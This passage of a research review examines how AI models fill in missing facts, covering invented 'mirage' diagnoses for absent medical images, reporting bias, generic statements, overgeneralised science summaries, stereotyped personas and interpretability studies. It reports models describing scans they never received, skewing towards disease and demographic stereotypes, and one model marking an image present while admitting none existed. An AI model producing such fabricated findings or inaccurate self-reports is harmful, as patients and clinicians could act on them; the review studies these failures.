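Researchers who test models on images often instruct them to base every statement on the visual evidence. Here, that instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Telling the model that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. In terms of the sum over missing facts, both additions are evidence that an image exists, so they make a reply that describes one more likely.

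The companies' own chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the same models did when outside software called them directly. That advantage disappeared when the prompt included a statement that there was an attachment. This matters for hospitals because software that passes scans to a model typically adds such a statement automatically.

### Why the invented findings lean towards disease

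Asadi and colleagues next tested what Gemini 3 Pro diagnoses when it is given no image. They told it that there was one attachment and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asadi and colleagues see a systematic skew towards alarming interpretations.

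Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation in which the missing fact is the image. Their formula is the same sum as for the antibiotic, with images in place of infections. Images tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so when the prompt is a medical question, the model assigns most of the probability to images of disease. Ahmed and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that models fill in a missing image this way. The idea fits the results without requiring any special tendency towards alarm.

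The prompt probably contributed too, since asking for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose. When asked only to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 invented a healthy patient. That reply could also do harm if the real scan showed a tumour.

### Later models and the effect of naming the patient

Newer models did much better when Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave nearly the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With no information about the patient, Claude gave no diagnosis in any of 300 attempts. GPT-5.4 invented one for 11% of the chest X-ray prompts and 19% of the skin prompts, and Gemini for about 6% and 2%. Part of this improvement may come from the required reply format, which made it easier to decline by including a field for whether an image was present and allowing the diagnosis to be left blank.

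When Vohra added "I am a 65-year-old white man" to the question about a mole, Claude, which had declined every time without it, diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time. When "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole" in that prompt, Claude declined in all 100 runs. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to wording. It invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and its most common diagnosis stayed the same in the one case where Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion". Gemini almost never invented a diagnosis for any patient. Claude would have scored perfectly on a safety test that used only the neutral prompt or only the word "lesion".

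In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A program that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would leave out that warning. The program also couldn't rely on the field for whether an image was present, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 replies.

In the sarcoidosis vignettes, Zack and colleagues named the disease and GPT-4 made up a Black patient. Vohra did the reverse, describing a 32-year-old Black patient and mentioning a chest X-ray that did not exist. GPT-5.4 answered with sarcoidosis 77% of the time, for men and women alike. Claude did so less often, and one of its replies described the diagnosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern".

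Vohra notes that biased training text and well-calibrated estimates of prevalence would push the answers in the same direction, since sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans and melanoma among older white men. But calibration can't explain the size of the effect. A large share of American sarcoidosis patients are Black, yet the chance that a Black adult has sarcoidosis is well under 1%. Most 32-year-olds who have a chest X-ray don't have sarcoidosis, whatever their race, and a calibrated guess would reflect that.

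### Blank images and other people's scans

A faulty upload can also deliver a black image or someone else's scan. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a black image, a different image of the same kind, or an unrelated image. They reported mirage rates as shares of all the questions, including the quarter with the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Converted to shares of the faulty inputs alone, the rates were 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

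Those figures are probably too high. The automated judge checked only for signs of uncertainty in the reply, so it counted a model as failing even if the model accurately described the wrong picture. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge that also had a caption of the image the model received. By that measure, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 45% of faulty inputs, compared with 98% in the data from Miah and colleagues. The two question sets differed but covered the same ten subject areas. Even the judge with captions flagged more replies than human annotators did.

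Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages most often for black images, at 74%, compared with about 38% for a wrong image of the same kind and 24% for an unrelated one. A real picture, even the wrong one, gives the model something else to describe. Larger versions of the model failed less often, and the version with 72 billion parameters had a rate of 28%. Wording mattered more than size, because an instruction to answer directly doubled the small model's rate to 90%.

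The strongest models can often detect a faulty image when the prompt asks them to. Miah and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank when it answered. This cut the failure rate on faulty inputs to about 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% for GPT-5.4, but it did not help BLIP2, the weakest model. So in most of their failures under the ordinary prompt, Claude and GPT-5.4 were able to see that the image was faulty.

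Speech recognition has a similar problem. During a long pause in a recording, a system such as OpenAI's Whisper can transcribe whole sentences that nobody spoke. The silence is like the black image, and the system fills it with text that its training data made likely.

### Right answers without the image

An invented description can still lead to the right answer, especially on a multiple-choice test. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, so a model that gets 60% without the images and 80% with them has a score of 75%. The models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80%.

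This result is less damning than it sounds because the mirage score doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so random guessing would get half of them right. If a model got 80% with the images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of about 63%.

A second experiment avoids this objection. Asadi and colleagues took a small, text-only version of Qwen2.5 and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not trained on, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it could not process X-rays, it must have learned to find many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options. That skill would not help a real patient,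 because it depends on having answer options to choose from. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

Telling a model that the image is missing reduces its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its scores fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five. They conclude that the model has two modes. In one it guesses cautiously from the question, and in the other it behaves as if the image were there and draws on patterns that it doesn't use when guessing.

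Test designers often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image, but this method will miss some of them. The claim about two modes has less support, because the comparison used only one model and the extra instruction also asked for the reasons behind each choice. A simpler possible explanation is that a prompt without any mention of a missing image looks more like test questions the model may have been trained on. In a separate comparison, just naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

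*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) also proposes two mechanisms, but divides them differently. The model either answers from the text alone, as the text-only Qwen must, or forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and uses it to answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to identify answers that stayed nearly the same without the image. The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where the short questions contain few clues to the answer, and they take this as a sign of the second mechanism. The evidence is correlational, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, removing guessable questions from a test would address only the first mechanism.

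Asadi and colleagues recommend removing questions that models can answer without the images. In their method, B-Clean, every model in a comparison first takes the test without images. The researchers discard any question that at least one model gets right, then give the models the remaining questions with the images restored. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three tests. MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three tests.

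Luck also accounts for part of this. MicroVQA questions have up to five options. If three models each picked one of five at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions are also harder than a fair sample. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from random guessing on ordinary five-option questions. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model guessed wrong from the text, so a model that still relies on its text-based guess when given the image will score below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability.

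### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" instead of "hallucination" for two reasons. In their view, a model hallucinates when it adds unsupported details within a valid frame, such as a made-up citation in an essay that the user requested. In a mirage, the model invents the frame itself by describing an image it was never given. They add that a mirage can still include a correct diagnosis, as when a model describes an absent scan as normal and the patient is healthy.

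Neither reason seems strong enough to put mirages outside the category. The older research on summaries already counted true additions as hallucinations when the source did not support them, as with the system that correctly added the year of the London election. A mirage also always includes at least one false claim, that there is an image. That false premise comes partly from the user. A user who asks "What does this scan show?" presupposes a scan, and in the 200-run experiment the prompt stated outright that there was one. The model answers as if the premise were true and fills in the details as it would for an unnamed patient.

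A mirage is therefore better understood as one kind of hallucination, though a separate name is useful because mirages need a different check. Comparing the diagnosis with the patient's true condition will miss every mirage in which the diagnosis happens to be right. A program that counts attachments can catch a missing scan before the model writes anything, but it won't detect a scan that belongs to someone else.

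## Commonsense prompts and statements about kinds of things

The scans that models invent are skewed towards disease, probably because people seldom publish pictures of healthy organs. Text about everyday things is similarly skewed, because people write down what is notable and leave out what they expect readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme call this habit reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013).

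Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States that year, motorcycles had more than 1,200 times as many crashes as planes, yet plane crashes came up in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme trace this partly to a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People also prefer interesting subjects.

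### The colour of sheep

According to the blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016), "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English. The ratio is 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean the phrase for "white sheep" is slightly more common.

Suppose that 90% of real sheep are white and 10% are black. A colour's share of the text is proportional to its share of the flock times the chance that a writer mentions it. The real odds of black to white are 1 to 9, so to reach 25 to 1, writers would have to mention the colour of a black sheep 225 times as readily as that of a white one. (Some of the excess has nothing to do with sheep, since many of the matches are film titles.)

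A model that copied these counts would describe a sheep as black 96% of the time. But a reader of the post searched for whole sentences and got 64 hits for "most sheep are white" and two for "most sheep are black", neither of which made that claim. The right answer is in the text, but in a different kind of sentence, so what a model writes about a sheep may depend on which kind of sentence the prompt resembles.

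### What models learn from skewed text

Early models reproduced the skew and sometimes made it worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, gave three of them bare prompts such as "The person is". The top verbs from BERT, which fills in blanks, were "killed", "married" and "dying". For actions ranging from blinking to dying, all three models' scores were further from real frequencies than raw counts of web phrases were. Given a prompt about a man turning on a tap, GPT-2 began one continuation with "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

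Colour allows a more careful test because researchers can ask people what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with a large collection of digitised books, in which "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For objects with one typical colour, the colour most often used with the object's name in the books matched the crowdworkers' choice only 44% of the time. The best of the small models they tested matched it 43% of the time.

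Much larger models did far better on the same objects. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) used prompts of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color", preceded by five solved examples. The largest GPT-3 model got 82% of the single-colour objects right, and the smallest got 20%. The researchers acknowledge that the word "most" may have helped, since writers often use it to state what is typical. So the large models had learned that bananas are yellow, but they might still have described a green one in a story.

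*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's probabilities reflect how people express things. Those probabilities match how often events occur only to the extent that writers report them without bias.

A larger model can't learn what almost nobody writes down. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from captioned images. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium will write "at the game today!" rather than count the 37 people in it. In LAION, a collection of web images, an estimated 0.1% of captions correctly described a spatial relation such as "left of". On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and what happens before or after an event, open models scored 54 points below people on average. Adding data, parameters or translated captions did not produce these skills, but captions from annotators told to include such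 details helped. Several of the models are now old, so the 54-point gap is probably out of date.

Claims that are common in text can also be false. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a misconception, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. This is the opposite of the trend for colours. People rarely write that most bananas are green, but they do write these misconceptions, often in wording that fits the question.

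These results are out of date. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that most of the improvement on TruthfulQA had come from post-training. Current assistants would probably get nearly all of the questions right, but that would prove little, because the answers have been public for five years and are very likely in their training data.

### Generic statements

Linguists call sentences like "Birds fly" generics, meaning that they describe a kind of thing without a word like "all", "most" or "some". This is a different sense of "generic" from the one in "generic prompt", such as the prompt about sarcoidosis. People accept "Birds fly" even though penguins don't, and "Ticks carry Lyme disease" even though most ticks don't. But they reject "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians. So whether people accept a generic depends on more than how many members of the kind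 have the property.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, build on an earlier experiment in which people rated such sentences. Two factors mattered. Prevalence, P, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, C, is how strongly the property points to the kind, from −3 to 3. A mane points strongly to a lion, but being male does not. For sentences that give a kind some property, acceptability A, also from −3 to 3, was roughly:

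A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

If 20% of the kind have a property and C is 0, A is −1.01 and people lean towards rejecting the sentence. If C is 2, A is 0.91 and they lean towards accepting it. At a prevalence of 90%, A is 1.79 when C is 0 and 2.31 when C is 2, so cue validity matters much less when the property is common.

Abassy and colleagues found that twelve models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, weighed the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. One difference was that the models' ratings barely changed when a property was dangerous or otherwise striking, such as carrying malaria, even though the models recognised it as striking. Psychologists have argued that people accept generics about such properties on little evidence. The strongest influence on the models' ratings was whether the model judged the sentence to be factually true.

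### From the kind to the individual

Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. The same inference from "Ticks carry Lyme disease" to "The tick that bit you carries Lyme disease" is a mistake.

Of the two factors, a claim about an individual depends on prevalence, the probability of the property given the kind, which plays the role of p(z | x) in the antibiotic example. Cue validity is the reverse, the probability of the kind given the property. Either factor can make a generic acceptable, and the wording doesn't indicate which one does. A model that has seen thousands of sentences linking ticks to Lyme disease has good evidence of a link, but not of what share of ticks are infected. Given a general prompt about a tick bite, it may well add an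 infection that the prompt didn't mention.

Many models also read generics too strongly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Several leading models did well on many patterns, but most models either failed to separate default conclusions from strict deductions or treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", which leaves no room for Tweety to be an exception. Asking models to reason step by step did not help. Among those that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average, although the drop varied widely. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, also found evidence of overgeneralisation.

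A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model is cautious about individuals. One of the patterns starts from "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license", and the expected answer is that Mary isn't an adult. GPT-4 agreed, though anyone asked about a real Mary would want to know more before drawing that conclusion.

### What exceptions do to a model's answer

In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested whether models handle exceptions as people do. They used about 650 everyday generics, such as "Birds fly", and a second set of abstract ones, such as "Birds have property P". From the everyday set, they kept the generics that a model accepted when first asked. They then showed the model its earlier "yes", added an exception such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again whether the generic was true.

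People still accept a generic such as "Birds fly" after hearing about exceptions such as penguins. All seven models, which were small or medium-sized open ones, became significantly less likely to accept the generic after seeing exceptions, and on the abstract set four of them never accepted it. Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' behavior as in line with human reasoning, but by their own account, rejecting a generic because of an exception is what a strict logician would do.

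The controls make either reading doubtful. Agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the generic ("Owls fly"), in one case to below 10% on the abstract set. It fell when the sentence was irrelevant too, such as "Hoes can be used to cut grass", and four of the seven models then agreed with everyday generics less than half the time. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer had been wrong. These models are obsolete, and newer ones may change their answers less, but the controls are still worth copying because without them the drop after "Penguins don't fly" would have looked like reasoning about penguins.

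### From a limited finding to a generic

Models also do the opposite, turning a result about particular people into a statement about a kind. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic statement, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

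One trial concluded that the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this conclusion by describing the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it added a claim about safety, which the conclusion did not mention.

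The table gives the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people trying not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Across the whole study, Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

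Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries.

Odds ratios can make an increase sound larger than it is. For ChatGPT-4o's summaries of abstracts, the study reports a ratio of about 9, but its table shows the share rising from 20% to 65%, a little over three times. The definition is also strict. It counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats, wording that many scientists would use themselves. The study measured only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the broader claim was false.

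Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. The prompt included the limits of the finding, and less random sampling may have kept the summary closer to them, though lowering the temperature can't supply a missing fact.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret scientific generics. According to a summary by Abassy and colleagues, the models rated such statements as more generalisable and more credible than people did. This matters because a model may turn the results of a 26-week trial into "dulaglutide is safe", and then tell a parent that the drug is safe for their son, even though his other illnesses were not in the prompt.

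### Personas from a personality test

A description of a person involves many such steps at once. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire with 24 yes/no items, such as whether the respondent tends to stay in the background on social occasions. Each model had to imagine the person and fill in eight attributes: age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The answers did not settle any of the eight. GPT-4o had filled in the 826 questionnaires while simulating respondents, and each model went through the full set ten times.

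| Model | Women | Non-binary | White | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% | 99% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 0.1% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3% | 62% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | under 0.1% | 99% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The personas were on average 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in large American cities. None was Muslim or Jewish. The models agreed on race far more than on gender, so some defaults are common to most models and others are specific to one model. Each model's figures hardly changed between runs.

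Personality does carry some information about these attributes. For example, women tend to score higher on neuroticism than men. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give the highest possible neuroticism score, Claude's share of women rose from 88% to 98%.

They then did the same for psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Claude's share of non-binary personas rose from 3% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 29% to 89%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high scores on this scale to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. If Claude's shift were a Bayesian update, the altered answers would have to favour a non-binary respondent about 870 times as strongly as the original ones did. No questionnaire of this kind could be that informative about gender, so the shift more likely comes from a stereotype. GPT-3.5's share barely changed, and Llama 3.1 70B made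 94% of its personas men. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, so these figures probably don't describe current models.

### When a typical default is the right answer

There is a good case for letting models fill gaps with typical details, because people do it constantly. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, by Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, describes such assumptions about kinds of things as crucial for understanding language. A listener who hears about a pencil doesn't ask whether it has been sharpened at both ends, and a model that asked such questions would be tiresome to use.

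Reporting bias makes text a poor record of the world, but it also strengthens the case, because if people mention what is unusual, their silence is evidence that things are normal. Suppose 90% of pet birds can fly, and someone asking about a flightless one would mention that it can't fly 80% of the time. Of every 100 people asking about a neighbour's bird, 90 are asking about one that can fly and just say "bird". The other 10 are asking about a flightless one, and only two of them just say "bird". When someone just says "bird", the chance that it can fly is therefore 90 out of 92, or about 98%.

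This only works if the speaker knows the missing fact, realises that it matters and would have mentioned anything unusual. The example of the neighbour's bird meets these conditions. The question about prednisone does not, because the dog's owner has probably not realised that the dose depends on weight, and there is no normal weight for a dog anyway. The failed upload does not meet them either, because the user believes the scan is attached, so their silence about what it shows is no evidence that it is normal. In the tick example, the property is rare to begin with, so even an informative silence would be evidence against infection.

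The harm a wrong guess could do also matters. A wrong dose can harm the dog, whereas the user can correct a wrong guess about the bird with a second message. A default that is sensible once can mislead when a model repeats it across a thousand patients or personas, because leaving a detail out of the prompt doesn't imply that it is the same for all of them.

Finally, a default has to give way to new facts. People are careful about this, sometimes more than the logic requires. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people often resist a default conclusion about an individual already known to be an exception in some other respect. Some models, by contrast, keep their early assumptions as a conversation goes on, so the defence is stronger for a one-line answer about a bird than for a long case history built on an invented infection.

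## What happens inside the model

The studies so far mostly compared what models wrote. With an open model, researchers can also read the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, and change them to see how the output changes. This lets them investigate where a default detail, such as the gender of an invented patient, comes from.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the probability of each possible next token.

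### How activation patching works

Activation patching means copying internal values from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the output changes. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan and colleagues used it on the small open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. They ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and saved each layer's MLP output at the word "Male". Then they ran a prompt that asked for a vignette about a disease, replaced the MLP's output at one token and one layer with the saved values, and let the model continue. They repeated this for different tokens and layers.

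To score each patch, they had the vignette begin with "Gender:" and looked at the probability that the next word was "Male". If p is that probability before the patch and p* is the probability after it, then

score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it made "Male" certain. If a patch raised the probability from 2% to 51%, for example, the score would be 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

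The main alternative to patching is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal values. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in the model, not whether the model uses it. Patching is a more direct test of use, because researchers change the internal values and observe the effect.

### The gender in a disease's name

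OLMo exaggerated gender differences much as GPT-4 had in the original vignette study. Women made up 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 64% and 76% of real American patients. Ahsan and colleagues averaged the patching scores over six diseases for which OLMo wrote about too many women. The patch had the most effect in layer 18, near the middle of the stack, at the last piece of the disease's name. (For sarcoidosis itself an earlier piece worked better, perhaps because the model recognises the word before reaching its end.)

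They then patched only that layer and position and generated 1,000 vignettes for each of the two diseases. Copying the "Male" values unchanged did not flip the gender, but when they multiplied the values by two or more, every vignette described a man. The writing hardly suffered, since the patched text was about as predictable to a second model as the original. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, became Mr. John Smith, 45, and both had multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.

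The patch also worked when the values came from a word other than "male". Ahsan and colleagues took values from the word "prostate" in a request for a prostate cancer vignette, and after scaling, these values made every patient a man. Inserting values from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into requests about colon cancer raised the share of women from 8% to 96% without scaling. The "prostate" values also changed "she" to "he" outside medicine, in sentences about why a nurse lost her job.

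These results suggest that the model associates a disease's name with a gender, so it has a default gender for the patient before it writes anything about them. This fits the probability account, in which the probabilities the model assigns to a missing detail depend on what the prompt does contain.

The evidence does not prove that the name "sarcoidosis" stores "female". A patch shows that inserting a male signal at this position can change the output, but not what signal was there before. Doubling the values may also overpower the rest of the calculation. The preeclampsia result avoids that problem, but preeclampsia affects only pregnant patients, while many men have sarcoidosis. A more direct test would copy the unscaled values from "sarcoidosis" into a request about colon cancer and count the women in the outputs.

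OLMo made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with about 38% in American data, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%. Patches affected race in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed race less reliably than gender, even with scaling. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

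A hidden default could also influence what else the model writes. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often after a "Female" patch than after a "Male" one, and about 8 points more often after a "Black" patch than after a "White" one. The race gap varied a good deal with the wording of the question. The experimenters supplied the gender or race, but a default that the model supplied might have a similar effect. A reader could not detect that default if the completion never mentioned it.

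These results come from one small model and a handful of diseases, and a larger model may be organised differently. Patching is also a poor way to correct the vignettes. It changed the patients from 98% women to 100% men, so a teacher who wanted the real proportion of 64% women would have to patch about 35% of the runs, and writing "man" in that share of the prompts is easier.

### When a common association suppresses a rare one

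A user who does write "man" may still get a woman. This is knowledge overshadowing, the effect behind the answer "Kim Jong Un" to a question about a famous singer in North Korea. In their experiments with common and rare patterns, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured R, the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it gave that answer to the common prompt. Varying one factor at a time, they fitted three curves:

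R = α log(P / P_c)
R = β log(L / L_c)
R = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the ratio of common to rare examples in the training data, L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part, and S is the number of parameters. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one of the seven words distinguishes the prompt, so L is 7. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100.

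The curves predicted new results fairly well. When Zhang, Li and colleagues further trained existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, the predicted rates were off by an average of 8%. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. In the group's 2024 experiments with random strings of tokens, Llama 2 7B had already reached 100% when one pattern was 100 times as common as the other.

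The claim about model size is weaker. In those same experiments, the average rate for the Pythia family of models was 77% at 160 million parameters, 78% at 1.4 billion and 82% at 2.8 billion. Phi-2, from another family, also has 2.8 billion parameters but averaged 89%. This 7-point difference between two models of the same size is larger than the 5-point range within Pythia, so some of the apparent effect of size may be a difference between families.

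Overshadowing can only happen when the prompt contains the rarer condition, because otherwise there is nothing to suppress. The model then answers almost as if the user had never typed that condition, so a specific prompt behaves like a general one. (Zhang, Li and colleagues also use this to detect the error, by deleting a word and checking how much the output changes.)

When the prompt is general, the model follows the common association without having to override a stated condition. The same imbalance in the training text probably causes models both to invent details and to ignore stated conditions. The more often that text describes women with sarcoidosis, the stronger the default will be, and the harder it may be for the word "man" to override it. But the fitted curves measure only how often a model ignores a stated condition, so they can't be used to predict how often a general prompt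 will produce a woman.

A condition stated in the prompt can also have too much influence. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three small models that could count the objects in a picture when asked how many there were. But when a prompt asked them to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three, they often described four. Across the models, 43% to 64% of replies matched the false number. Disabling three to ten attention heads cut this to between 1% and 10%. Those heads seem to copy a number from the prompt, so disabling them would probably do little to stop a model from adding default details that the prompt doesn't contain.

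### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have partly traced how this happens for questions about named people and things. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, which makes them easier to interpret than the raw values.

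Researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of open models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features inside the model were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

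The "known" and "unknown" features affect whether the model answers. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Boosting the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before post-training, so post-training probably reused an existing signal.

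The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally fetch facts about it, such as a player's team. But a model can recognise a name without having correct facts about it. A follow-up post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that steering still worked in Arabic when the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains the method. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute that imitates them, then draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to a particular output.

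In Claude, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it says that it can't find a record of him. Boosting "known answer" features during the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Given only the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without the conversational format, Claude continued with pickleball.

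The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined. This account is incomplete, because boosting the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

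The words in a general prompt, such as "sarcoidosis", "prednisone" and "dog", are usually familiar to the model. If familiar topics suppress the "can't answer" features, a question about a dog's dose might suppress them, as Karpathy's name did, even though the dog's weight is missing. This would help explain why models answer such questions so readily, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it by measuring the same features on the dog question with and without the weight.

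### Signals that information is missing

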